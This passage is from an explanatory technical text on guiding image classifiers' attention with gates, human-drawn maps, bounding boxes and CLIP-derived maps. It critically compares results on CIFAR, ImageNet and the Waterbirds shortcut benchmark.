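Fukui and colleagues compared the two forms on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using ResNets of five depths. The average error was 27.45% for the plain networks, 26.26% with the first form and 26.17% with the second. The second form did better on four of the five networks, and they made it the default. They explain that it emphasises the peaks of the map without reducing the other features to zero.

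| Image set | Network | Error without ABN | Error with ABN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.43% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 24.14% | 22.82% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-110 | 2.18% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 26.24% | 25.55% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.19% | 21.37% |
| 432 car models (CompCars) | ResNet-101 | 9.8% | 2.9% |

Rebuilding VGG-16 for CAM raised its ImageNet error to 27.42%, whereas ABN provides an attention map without such an increase. ABN's accuracy gain can be tiny, however. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of ResNeXt, a stronger network, only from 3.84% to 3.80%.

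These comparisons don't isolate the gate's effect. The attention branch also adds layers and a second classification loss, and either could help the feature extractor learn. A network with both branches but no multiplication would have separated the gate's effect from the effects of these additions.

### Reading the gate as an explanation

A gate seems to be a better explanation than a Grad-CAM map because the network multiplies its features by the gate's values. One can also change those values and see whether the prediction changes.

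Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019), in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, edited the gates by hand for 1,000 ImageNet pictures that an ABN had misclassified. In one picture labelled "Dalmatian", the gate highlighted a football and the network predicted "soccer ball". When the researchers moved the highlight to the dog, the prediction changed to "Dalmatian". Editing the gates corrected 16.8% of the 1,000 predictions. The share of pictures whose correct class was missing from the network's top five fell from 19.0% to 15.8%.

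The gate therefore influences the answer, but 83.2% of the answers stayed wrong, even though the editors knew the correct class. Some of these pictures may show classes that the network confuses whichever region the gate emphasizes.

The default formula also doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores regions where the heatmap is blank. Where $M$ is 0, the factor $1+M$ is 1, and the features pass unchanged. If $M$ were 0 everywhere, the heatmap would be blank, but the perception branch would still receive all the extractor's features and could classify the image from them.

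In the toy network, a gate of (1, 0; 0, 0) in the first form removes the second feature, which detects water. In the default form, the first feature map doubles to (8, 0; 0, 0) and the second stays at (0, 0; 0, 4), so the score becomes 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The water adds 0.5, as it did without the gate.

The default gate can at most double a feature, and later layers can easily outweigh that. With class weights of 0.1 and 2 instead of 1 and 0.5, water would supply 2.0 of a total score of 2.2, even though the gate still amplified only the top left. A low value in an ABN heatmap means that the network did not amplify that region, but it may still have used it.

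The first form supports a stronger reading, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. It still doesn't completely block information from closed cells, since a sigmoid never quite reaches zero and the features in an open cell can carry information from a closed one. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a supervised gate with a bypass improved Grad-CAM maps as much as one without, so a better-looking map wouldn't show which form a model uses.

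Another limit is that all classes share one gate. In a picture of a terrier and a seat belt, Fukui and colleagues' gate highlighted both objects. Only the layers after the gate determine which object the network names, and the gate does not show how.

### Retraining on hand-edited maps

Mitsuhara and colleagues next used edited attention maps as training targets. Forty-three people edited 30,917 maps for misclassified training pictures from the 100 ImageNet classes on which the network did worst. They added or removed highlights by dragging a mouse, and the tool showed how the network's top three answers changed as they worked. The edited maps may therefore record both what people consider relevant and what made this particular network answer correctly.

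For two other image sets, the researchers built the target maps from existing annotations. In an earlier project, people had circled the parts of bird photographs they looked at to tell two species apart. Areas where the circles clustered densely got high values in the map. For retina photographs from the IDRiD collection, the targets were doctors' outlines of diseased areas.

The retraining adds the distance between the gate $M$ and the human map $M'$ to ABN's two losses:

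$$L = L_{att} + L_{per} + \gamma\,\lVert M'(x) - M(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The factor $\gamma$ scales the map loss, which would otherwise be larger than the other two. Retraining updates both branches but leaves the feature extractor frozen, so it can change how the network uses the extracted features but not the features themselves.

| Image set | Network | Accuracy of ABN | Accuracy after retraining on human maps |
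|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 of the worst classes | ResNet-50 | 88.80% | 89.20% |
| ImageNet, 100 worst classes | ResNet-152 with channel attention | 68.84% | 69.12% |
| Birds, trained from scratch | ResNet-50 | 31.68% | 37.42% |
| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 71.68% | 72.07% |
| Retinas | ResNet-50 | 97.22% | 99.17% |

(The paper labels its bird results as errors, but its text discusses them as accuracies. The top-5 values are also higher than the top-1 values, which is impossible for errors.)

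The human maps helped most when the network was trained on a small bird dataset without pretraining. The pretrained version gained only 0.39 points. The retina dataset has just 201 images, so the gain there amounts to about four images. The comparison also lacks a network given the same extra training without the map loss, which would show how much of each gain came from the human maps.

The gate matched the human maps more closely, as expected, because the loss penalizes differences between them. For ResNet-50, the mean squared difference between the two fell from 0.550 to 0.205 on bird images and from 0.129 to 0.090 on retinal images.

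Mitsuhara and colleagues also tested the maps by changing the image. The deletion score tracks the class score as they remove the most highlighted regions first, so lower is better. The insertion score tracks it as they add those regions to an empty image, so higher is better. Retraining improved both scores for all three ResNets on both image sets. However, the insertion score also rises when a network becomes more confident of the right class, even if its map stays the same.

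In the same tests, the retrained gates had better insertion scores than Grad-CAM in all six cases, but Grad-CAM had better deletion scores in three. The gates were therefore not consistently better at identifying which pixels mattered, even though they are part of the network's calculation.

### The ClickMe game

Editing maps by hand is slow. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected far more maps with an online game, ClickMe. The player saw an ImageNet picture with its class name and painted over the parts most informative for recognising it. A neural network received only the painted parts and classified the object. The round ended when the network's top five answers included the right class or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and the best players won gift cards.

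Over about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures. They mostly painted animals' faces and the fronts of vehicles. Two players' maps of the same picture had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different pictures.

Linsley and colleagues checked whether players had learned to mark what helped the network instead of what people use. The 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first.

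A separate experiment tested whether the painted parts help people to recognise objects. The researchers flashed partly hidden pictures for 0.4 seconds and asked 120 people whether each showed an animal. Accuracy reached its maximum with only 6% of the pixels visible when those pixels came from the most important ClickMe regions. When they came from regions that had caught people's eye in an earlier study, accuracy reached its maximum only once the whole picture was visible.

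Linsley and colleagues then used the maps to supervise a gate. Their global-and-local attention module, GALA, computes a gate value between −1 and 1 for every cell of every feature map. One part of the module uses each feature map's average over the whole image to decide which features matter, and another part decides which places matter. They put GALA modules at six layers of a ResNet-50 and trained with

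$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_{l}\left\lVert \frac{R^l}{\lVert R^l\rVert_2} - \frac{A^l}{\lVert A^l\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $R^l$ is the human map, resized to fit layer $l$, and $A^l$ is the gate, reduced to one value per cell by taking the square root of the summed squares over all feature maps. This discards the sign, so a gate value of −1, which reverses a feature, counts as much as a value of 1, which leaves it unchanged. The divisions make the loss compare the patterns of the two maps but not their overall strength.

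GALA also has a bypass, because each ResNet block adds its ungated input to its gated output. A zero in the gate blocks only what that block has computed, and features from earlier layers still reach the next block.

The table gives the results for networks trained on the pictures with ClickMe maps. The last column is for networks trained on all of ImageNet, where only about 16% of the training pictures had maps. Agreement is the rank correlation with a human map, as a percentage of the correlation between two people's maps.

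| Network | Error, ClickMe pictures only | Agreement with people | Error, all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 43.61 | 28.60% |
| GALA, labels only | 53.90% | 64.21 | 27.28% |
| GALA, boxes around the human maps | 58.14% | 76.42 | 27.24% |
| GALA, ClickMe maps | 49.29% | 88.56 | 26.17% |

The human maps lowered GALA's error by 4.6 points on the smaller collection and by 1.1 points on the full one. As with the birds, they helped more when training images were scarce.

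Closer agreement with people did not always improve accuracy. On the smaller collection, training with boxes raised agreement by 12 points but also raised the error by 4 points. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the detail in the ClickMe maps matters. A box includes the background around a wheel or a face, while a ClickMe map ranks the parts inside it.

The gate was also necessary for the full benefit. When the researchers trained the feature maps of a plain ResNet-50 to match the human maps, its error fell only to 61.32% and its agreement dropped to 31.18.

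The learned attention carried over to new pictures. On 2,055 photographs from COCO, another image collection, the average IoU between the gate's highlighted area and the object rose from 0.03 to 0.26. But the accuracy tests all used ordinary ImageNet pictures, which don't expose shortcuts.

### Harmonising gradients with human maps

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used the ClickMe maps without a gate. They first compared the maps with the input gradients of 84 existing networks, again scoring the match as a percentage of the agreement between people. DenseNet121 scored highest, at only 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison, classified 85.8% of the ImageNet pictures correctly but scored 22%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people tended to fall as accuracy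 rose.

The average of all the ClickMe maps, which is the same for every image, beat half of the 84 networks. The centred blob also did well in the localisation tests.

Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with a loss they named the neural harmonizer. With $g(x)$ for the map of input gradients and $\phi$ for the human map, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z\big(P_i(g(x))\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\right\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

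The function $P_i$ produces $N$ versions of a map, from sharp to coarse, because brush strokes in a game are not accurate to the pixel. The function $z$ shifts and scales each version to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign keeps only the positive values, which mark the most important areas. The scaling also prevents the network from lowering the map loss by shrinking its gradients. For training images without a human map, only the classification loss and the penalty on large weights apply.

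The largest effect was on ViT, a transformer. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. The convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 agreed with people much more but barely improved in accuracy.

Fel and colleagues also tested the networks' answers against people's. They showed 199 people pictures in which only part of the object was visible and gave them 0.55 seconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. The visible part started from the regions that players of Clicktionary, a forerunner of ClickMe with two human players, had found most important. The networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object became visible.

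Harmonised networks, particularly ViT, followed the human curve more closely than other networks of similar accuracy, although the loss contains no term for this. This is good evidence that the training changed how the networks classify. However, the test showed the networks regions that people had chosen, which favours networks trained on such regions, and it did not include misleading backgrounds.

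The improvement did not extend to attention rollout, which combines a transformer's internal attention weights across its layers into one map. The rollout's correlation with the human maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonised one, so inspecting only the rollouts would not have revealed the change in behaviour. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonising changed how ViT combines visual information but not how it allocates attention.

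### Masks learned without human maps

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, try to get a useful gate from class labels alone, as ABN does, but with values of exactly 0 or 1. They add a second pathway to a convolutional network. It starts from the deepest, coarsest features and works back towards finer ones. At each stage $\ell$, a small network estimates a binary mask $B_\ell$ and multiplies it into the processed features $T_\ell$:

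$$O_\ell = T_\ell \odot B_\ell .$$

The network enlarges the result, adds it to the masked features of the next finer stage, and classifies the image from the final sum. Each stage also has its own classification loss. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to get a useful gradient despite the hard mask. The trick adds random noise to the choice and computes gradients from a smooth approximation.

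A closed cell passes nothing at its stage, so AIM lacks the bypass in ABN's default formula, although another stage's mask can still be open at the same place. An optional loss, $(r-\tau)^2$, pushes the share of open cells $r$ towards a target $\tau$, which falls during training from 1 to 0.35 or 0.25.

The direction of the second pathway mattered. When Alshami and colleagues put the masks into the original network, from early layers to late ones, the masks tended to stay fully open. That version reached 84.0% accuracy on the CUB birds, compared with 88.7% for the corresponding AIM network.

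Unlike the studies with human maps, AIM's main tests used misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on artificial land or water backgrounds. In training, the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the pictures, depending on the version. TravelingBirds gives each of 200 species its own type of scene in training and shuffles the scenes for the test. The table shows results for ConvNeXt-tiny. The first number in each cell is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy for TravelingBirds, and the second is the energy of the Grad-CAM map inside the bird's outline. "Finer" and "coarser" describe the last stage that the second pathway reaches.

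| Network | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIM | 81.6 / 68.3 | 39.6 / 57.2 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| AIM, finer, 25% open | 91.2 / 77.1 | 73.6 / 60.1 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| AIM, finer, 35% open | 90.7 / 63.0 | 77.1 / 57.2 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| AIM, coarser, 25% open | 92.7 / 75.0 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| AIM, coarser, 35% open | 92.3 / 71.7 | 78.1 / 68.5 | 71.0 / 77.7 |

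All four settings improved accuracy on all three tests, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the right one. The maps improved less consistently. With the finer pathway and 35% of cells open, worst-group accuracy on the 95% version rose by 9 points while the energy inside the outline fell by 5. On the 100% version, the same setting nearly doubled worst-group accuracy and left the energy unchanged. Judging these networks by their Grad-CAM scores would have meant rejecting a classifier that had become much less dependent on the background.

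It is less clear how AIM finds the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network restricted to a few regions will select the features that generalise best. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, however, the background predicts every training label, so the labels alone don't favour the bird over the background. One likely reason AIM still selects the bird is that all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

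## Photographs and Waterbirds: guidance from boxes and from language

AIM made classifiers less dependent on the background without anyone marking the birds. Marking them should help further, but drawing a box on every training image takes a lot of work. Two groups of researchers tested guidance that requires less work on Waterbirds, one of the datasets used for AIM. One group used boxes for only 1% of the training images. The other wrote a short phrase, such as "a photo of a bird", and used a pretrained model to locate the bird.

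### A dataset with a planted shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by combining birds from the CUB photographs with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene pictures. The land backgrounds are forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes. The classifier has to label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird.

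In the original version of Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds have the matching background. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) generated a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which all of them do. Both test sets mix birds and backgrounds evenly.

| Group | Training images, 95% version | Training images, 100% version | Test images |
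|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 95% of the training images right in the first version and all of them in the second. On either test set it gets exactly half right, misclassifying every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups, is therefore 0%, which makes such a rule easy to detect.

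Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 95% version using standard training. Its accuracy was 97.3% on test images weighted in the same proportions as the training set, but only 60.0% in the worst group. The network had classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised these exceptions without learning much from them about waterbirds.

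Their own remedy, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), uses no map. It minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image, raised it to 84.6%. But someone has to record the background of every training image, and the training set must contain some exceptions.

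In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every landbird appears against a land background and every waterbird against water. The labels therefore fit "landbird or waterbird" and "land or water" equally well, and a box around the bird identifies which task the classifier is meant to learn.

### Four losses on a strip of four cells

Rao and colleagues compared three guidance losses from earlier work with one of their own. Write $M_i$ for the box, with a value of 1 inside and 0 outside, and $A_i^+$ for the positive part of the map. Dividing $A^+$ by its maximum gives $\hat A^+$, and dividing the signed map by its largest absolute value gives $\hat A$. With $N$ cells in the map, the losses are

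$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|M_i-\hat A_i^+\big|, \qquad \mathrm{PPCE} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i\log \hat A_i^+,$$

$$\mathrm{RRR}^* = \sum_i (1-M_i)\,\hat A_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{Energy} = -\frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}.$$

PPCE stands for per-pixel cross-entropy. RRR* extends the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to any kind of map. The Energy loss is the negative of the energy in box.

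Take a strip of four cells with a box over the first two, and a map with the values (4, 1, 0, 1). Dividing by the maximum gives (1, 0.25, 0, 0.25). The four losses are then

- $L_1$: (0 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.25
- PPCE: −(log 1 + log 0.25)/2 = 0.69
- RRR*: 0² + 0.25² = 0.06
- Energy: −(4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 0 + 1) = −0.83

These values have different scales, so comparing them is pointless. It is more useful to alter the map and see which losses change.

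| Map | $L_1$ | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0, 1), the example | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.83 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), one cell in the box | 0.25 | infinite | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0), the box filled evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4), the whole strip | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

$L_1$ and PPCE reach their minimum only if the map fills the box. Suppose the first cell holds a bird's head and the second only the sky beside it. A map that highlights only the head would then be ideal, but its $L_1$ loss is no lower than that of the original map, and its PPCE is infinite. RRR* and Energy reach their minimum with this map because neither depends on how the evidence is distributed inside the box.

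PPCE's second weakness is that it doesn't measure attention outside the box, so a map that covers the whole strip gets a perfect score. Training with PPCE therefore doesn't directly penalize a network for using a shortcut in the background.

All the losses except RRR* also discard the map's negative values, so a patch of water that counts against the label "landbird" adds nothing to $L_1$, PPCE or Energy, however strongly the network relies on it.

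### Guiding networks on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several labelled objects. An unguided network may, for example, treat a person as evidence of a bicycle because the two often appear together.

The experiments used three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own kind of map. For the ordinary network, the map was each pixel multiplied by its gradient. For the second, an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, the map came from integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a blank image to the real one. This normally takes many backward passes, but an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN can do it exactly in one.

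The third was a B-cos network, whose score for an image $x$ equals a weighted sum of the pixels, $W(x)^\top x$. The weights depend on the image, and training pushes them to align with it. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives a map of exactly how much each pixel contributed to the score.

(Even this map doesn't say what would happen if a pixel were removed, because the weights would change too.)

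The researchers applied guidance at the input, at the last convolutional layer or at layers in between. They trained each combination with three values of $\lambda$ and evaluated the network after every pass through the data. Because a network with a better map often classified slightly worse, they kept every network that no other beat on all three measures (F1, energy in box and IoU) instead of picking the best one per combination. They called one loss better than another only if it gave the better trade-off throughout.

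The Energy loss gave the best energy in box on both collections and for all three kinds of network, and the $L_1$ loss nearly always gave the best IoU. This is as expected, since each loss closely resembles the measure on which it did best. $L_1$ is the better choice for finding the whole object, and Energy is better for making the classifier avoid the background.

The two losses differ more clearly on a finer measure, the share of the evidence inside the box that falls on the object itself. Rao and colleagues could calculate this because some of the VOC test images have masks as well as boxes. Energy scored higher than $L_1$ for every network and layer they tested. The Energy loss does not dictate where evidence falls inside the box, and this evidently let the networks concentrate their evidence on the object, although no training annotation separated the object from the background.

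B-cos networks had the best pixel-level maps before guidance, and their maps improved the most with it. The B-cos network's highest energy-in-box score was 71.7, at an F1 of 79.4%. The highest score was 62.3 for the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, at an F1 of 68.9%, and 55.8 for the ordinary network, at an F1 of 69.0%. Rao and colleagues suspect that the pixel-level maps of the other two networks are too noisy to train on. Guidance improved the maps of all three networks at the last convolutional layer, where maps are coarser and smoother.

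Guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer also improved its pixel map, nearly as much as guiding the pixel map directly, and made training 1.7 times as fast. This improvement is more informative than the main comparison of losses because the pixel map wasn't part of the training objective. But it doesn't test the network's behaviour, since both maps come from the same network and method of attributing the score.

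### Few boxes and loose boxes

Annotation effort depends on how many images must be annotated and how carefully. Rao and colleagues used boxes instead of masks from the start, then tried to reduce both the number of annotated images and the care each one required.

On VOC, they kept boxes for only 1% of the training images, or 25 photographs. Because most images no longer contributed to the guidance loss, they raised its weight. Energy in box still rose by up to 23.0 percentage points with a 0.3-point drop in F1, while IoU rose by only 1.4 points with a 2.5-point drop in F1. So 25 boxes were enough to move the evidence off the background but not to make the maps cover whole objects. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

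To imitate careless annotators, the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results hardly changed for the networks trained with the Energy loss but got steadily worse for those trained with the $L_1$ loss.

The strip of four cells shows why. If the box grows to cover the third cell, which is background, the map (4, 1, 0, 1) still has 5/6 of its energy inside the box, so the Energy loss stays at −0.83, but the $L_1$ loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. To lower it again, training has to extend the map over the third cell, which rewards the network for using the background.

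The tolerance has a limit, because a shortcut inside the box is not penalized. If the third cell held the water behind a duck, the enlarged box would keep Energy, too, from penalizing evidence from the water. In varied photographs, enlarging boxes by a fixed amount mostly adds harmless background. It might do more damage where the shortcut lies right beside the object, like the rulers in the skin photographs.

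### The price on ordinary test images

Better maps usually came with slightly worse classification on VOC and COCO. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so bicycles often appear with riders in both. A network that uses the rider to recognise a half-hidden bicycle will often be right, but guidance discourages it from using the rider.

This pattern has exceptions. Some ordinary networks guided at the last layer, and some $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs guided at either end, improved in both energy in box and F1. The best of the $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs gained 7.2 points of energy in box and 1.4 points of F1. However, the guided networks started from the trained unguided ones and had up to 50 more passes through the data. Comparing them with networks trained equally long without guidance would show whether the boxes produced the gain in F1.

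A small loss of accuracy on familiar images may be a sign that guidance has worked, as it probably was for Schramowski and colleagues' leaf classifier. But accuracy can also fall because the guidance loss has disrupted training. Telling the two apart requires test images with misleading backgrounds, because accuracy on ordinary test images can fall in either case.

### Waterbirds with 48 boxes

For Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues again used boxes for a random 1% of the training images, or about 48 images. To decide when to stop training, they used validation images in which every bird had the matching background. The published validation set includes birds on mismatched backgrounds, so using it would have revealed information about the test.

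In their main result, guiding B-cos networks at the input raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1% with Energy and to 51.1% with $L_1$.

The name "worst group" is misleading here. In the full results in the paper's appendix, landbirds on water scored even lower than that group, and guidance helped them much less.

| Network | Guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
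|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Energy, input | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | $L_1$, input | 51.1% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | None | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary | Energy, input | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | Energy, last layer | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary | $L_1$, last layer | 55.4% | 57.1% | 77.8% |

By the usual definition, Energy raised the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 37.2% to 40.4%, and $L_1$ did not raise it. Part of the improvement on waterbirds may come from answering "waterbird" more often, which helps one of these groups and harms the other. Averaging the two groups removes most of this effect. The average rises from about 40% to 48% with Energy and to 44% with $L_1$, so guidance helped, but the network still classified these images by the background more often than by the bird.

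The best results in the table come from the ordinary ResNet-50 guided at its last layer. With Energy, its lowest group rose from 39.6% to 56.1%. Guiding the same network at the input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land, which fits the suspicion that its pixel maps are too noisy to train on. So the B-cos networks' advantage on VOC did not carry over to this test. A user who chose the network with the sharpest maps would have chosen one that relied more on the background. (The guided results average four runs, and the scores at the last layer varied by several points between runs.)

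Rao and colleagues also reversed the task. They kept the same training images and labels but marked the region outside the box as relevant, so that the network would learn to tell land from water instead of landbirds from waterbirds. On waterbirds on land, the B-cos network's accuracy at identifying the background rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with Energy and to 58.8% with $L_1$.

The two tasks share one unguided network, so their results can be compared on a single scale, the share of answers that match the bird. When bird and background disagree, every answer matches exactly one of them. For waterbirds on land, the share matching the bird was 43.4% without guidance, 56.1% with guidance towards the bird and 37.2% with guidance towards the background. The corresponding shares for landbirds on water were 37.2%, 40.4% and 29.8%.

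The same loss moved the answers in opposite directions, depending only on which region the researchers marked. This rules out one explanation of the gains, that any extra loss stabilises training and makes a network better overall.

### A phrase in place of a box

Petryk and colleagues' method, GALS (Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification), replaces the boxes with teaching maps from CLIP, the network that supplied boxes in Murtaza and colleagues' localisation tests.

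CLIP has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the Web made the lists for matching images and captions similar. The similarity of two lists can therefore serve as a score, and Grad-CAM can compute a map for it as it does for a class score. For Waterbirds, the texts were "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and the average of the two maps became the teaching map.

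The map has only 7×7 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels of the image. Petryk and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the image and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. With $A_i$ for the teaching map of image $x_i$, $y$ for the classifier's output and $m$ for the number of images in the batch, their guidance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\lVert (1-A_i)\odot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big\rVert_1 .$$

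This is the same gradient penalty, with a graded mask instead of a binary one. A pixel that CLIP scores 0.9 receives a tenth of the full penalty, and one it scores 0.1 receives nine tenths. Training can still leave some gradient outside the bird if that lowers the classification loss enough to offset the penalty.

The researchers also tried guiding the classifier's own Grad-CAM map or the gate of an Attention Branch Network (ABN), but the gradient penalty gave the most consistent results for the class with fewer images. Penalising evidence where CLIP's map was low worked slightly better than requiring the classifier's map to match CLIP's.

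GALS needs one phrase for a whole dataset, whereas Rao and colleagues needed 48 boxes and group DRO needs a background label for each of the 4,795 training images. GALS doesn't need CLIP after training. Petryk and colleagues also tested using CLIP itself to classify the birds. All the other networks in the table are ResNet-50s, and their scores are averages of ten runs.

| Method | Average of the four groups, 95% version | Worst group, 95% version | Average of the four groups, 100% version | Worst group, 100% version |
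|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training on Waterbirds | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Simple classifier trained on CLIP's features | 80.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary training | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| ABN | 86.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

CLIP was poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds but useful for locating the bird. "Bird" is a common word in captions, while "landbird" is rare. Combining CLIP with a classifier suits such cases, because CLIP only has to locate the general kind of object, and the classifier learns the finer distinction from its labels.

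To check which parts of an image the networks relied on, Petryk and colleagues used RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and records how the class score changes. The highest point of the resulting map fell on the bird in 59.3% of Waterbirds-100 images for GALS and 46.5% for ordinary training. This is stronger evidence than an improved gradient map would be, because the training objective included gradients but not RISE maps.

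In the same test, ABN's RISE maps peaked on the bird in only 26.0% of the Waterbirds-100 images, far less often than with ordinary training, yet ABN's worst-group accuracy was seven points higher.

### Meat, people and missing birds

Petryk and colleagues also tested GALS on data without a planted shortcut. One task was to classify photographs of five red meat dishes, where the plates were cluttered and some training labels were wrong. Guided by the phrases "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat", GALS raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. ABN reached 69.4% without using any phrases.

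Another task used COCO photographs of people, with labels for apparent gender taken from the captions. The training set had more than twice as many men as women, and people's surroundings were correlated with their labels. Guiding attention towards "a person" raised the share of women labelled correctly from 66.8% to 74.2%, but lowered the share of men from 83.6% to 79.8%. The average of the two shares rose by less than two points, so the guidance mostly evened out the errors between women and men.

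The method fails when CLIP does not find the bird or the meat, because the teaching map then marks the wrong region and the classifier learns to use the distraction. Petryk and colleagues show examples from both datasets. They expect trouble with phrases that combine several conditions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", and warn that CLIP may pass on prejudices from its Web captions. Like supervision with boxes, the method requires the shortcut to occupy different pixels from the object, so it could not stop an age classifier from relying on people's race.

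GALS can also change the task. Guided by phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", a network trained on the same Waterbirds-100 images learned to classify the background, with worst-group accuracy 7.3 points higher than the 72.9% achieved by ordinary training.

However, that experiment exposes a problem with the comparison. The unguided results for the two tasks can't come from the same network, although ordinary training doesn't use the phrase and so might be expected to produce similar networks for both. Accuracy averaged over the four groups was 69.8% for birds and 86.8% for backgrounds. On the two groups where bird and background disagree, a single network's four accuracies (one per task in each group) must add up to 200 points. The reported averages imply at least 226, even if both networks were perfect on the other two groups.

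The unguided networks differed considerably, most likely because Petryk and colleagues tuned theirs on validation images that mixed birds and backgrounds and were labeled for the task. These images include combinations missing from the training set, so they can influence which network is chosen even without guidance. Rao and colleagues avoid this by using a stricter validation set, so their scores are hard to compare with those for GALS.

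### Guidance against methods without it

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares GALS with methods that use no spatial information. Two of these give more weight to difficult training images. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains a network, finds the images it gets wrong and trains again with more weight on them. "Learning from failure" (LfF) trains two networks side by side and, when training the second, gives more weight to images that are hard for the first. All the networks are based on ResNet-50.

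| Method | Extra information | Worst group, 95% version | Worst group, 100% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| LfF | None | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| JTT | None | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | Background labels | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| GALS | A phrase | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| SupER | A phrase | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary training on birds alone | Backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

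GALS scores close to its original results, but they no longer look impressive. On the 95% version it scores 11 points below JTT, which needs neither a phrase nor CLIP. When the training set contains even a few exceptions, finding them and giving them more weight seems to work better than guiding the gradient. On the 100% version GALS scores about six points below both LfF and JTT, though its scores and JTT's vary by more than five points between runs.

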